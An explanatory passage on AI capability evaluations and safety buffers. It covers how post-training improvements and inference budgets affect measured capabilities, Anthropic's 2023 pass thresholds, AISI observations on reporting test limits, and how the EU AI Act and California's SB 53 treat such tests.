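Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that rules for large training runs would miss most later improvements, because those improvements often take less than 1% of the original training compute. They recommended testing models with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower limit on the model's capabilities. Developers could then add a safety buffer by introducing protective measures, such as restricted access, before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

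Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached a warning level if it passed half of the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense given repeated sampling, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The right buffer size depends on how thorough the test was. Suppose a developer considers 8-hour cybersecurity tasks dangerous and introduces protective measures at 2.5 hours. At AISI's frontier, a test with 2.5 million tokens would give a horizon of about 2 hours, too short to trigger the measures, although the same model could already handle 14-hour tasks with 50 million tokens. Testing with the larger budget would reveal this without any buffer, but a buffer is still needed for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

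Davidson and colleagues thought a smaller buffer might be enough if developers monitor how customers use a model and stop dangerous modifications. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not once people can download it and run it elsewhere.

Companies do not yet describe their tests consistently enough for outsiders to judge such margins. In March 2026, AISI observed that only some organisations report the limits they set on tokens, turns, time or cost. According to Ord, the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act requires developers to account for inference compute. He adds that Article 51 allows the EU's AI Office to place a model in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, so regulators could rely more on tests with large inference budgets. California's SB 53 does not allow regulators to replace its compute threshold with such tests.
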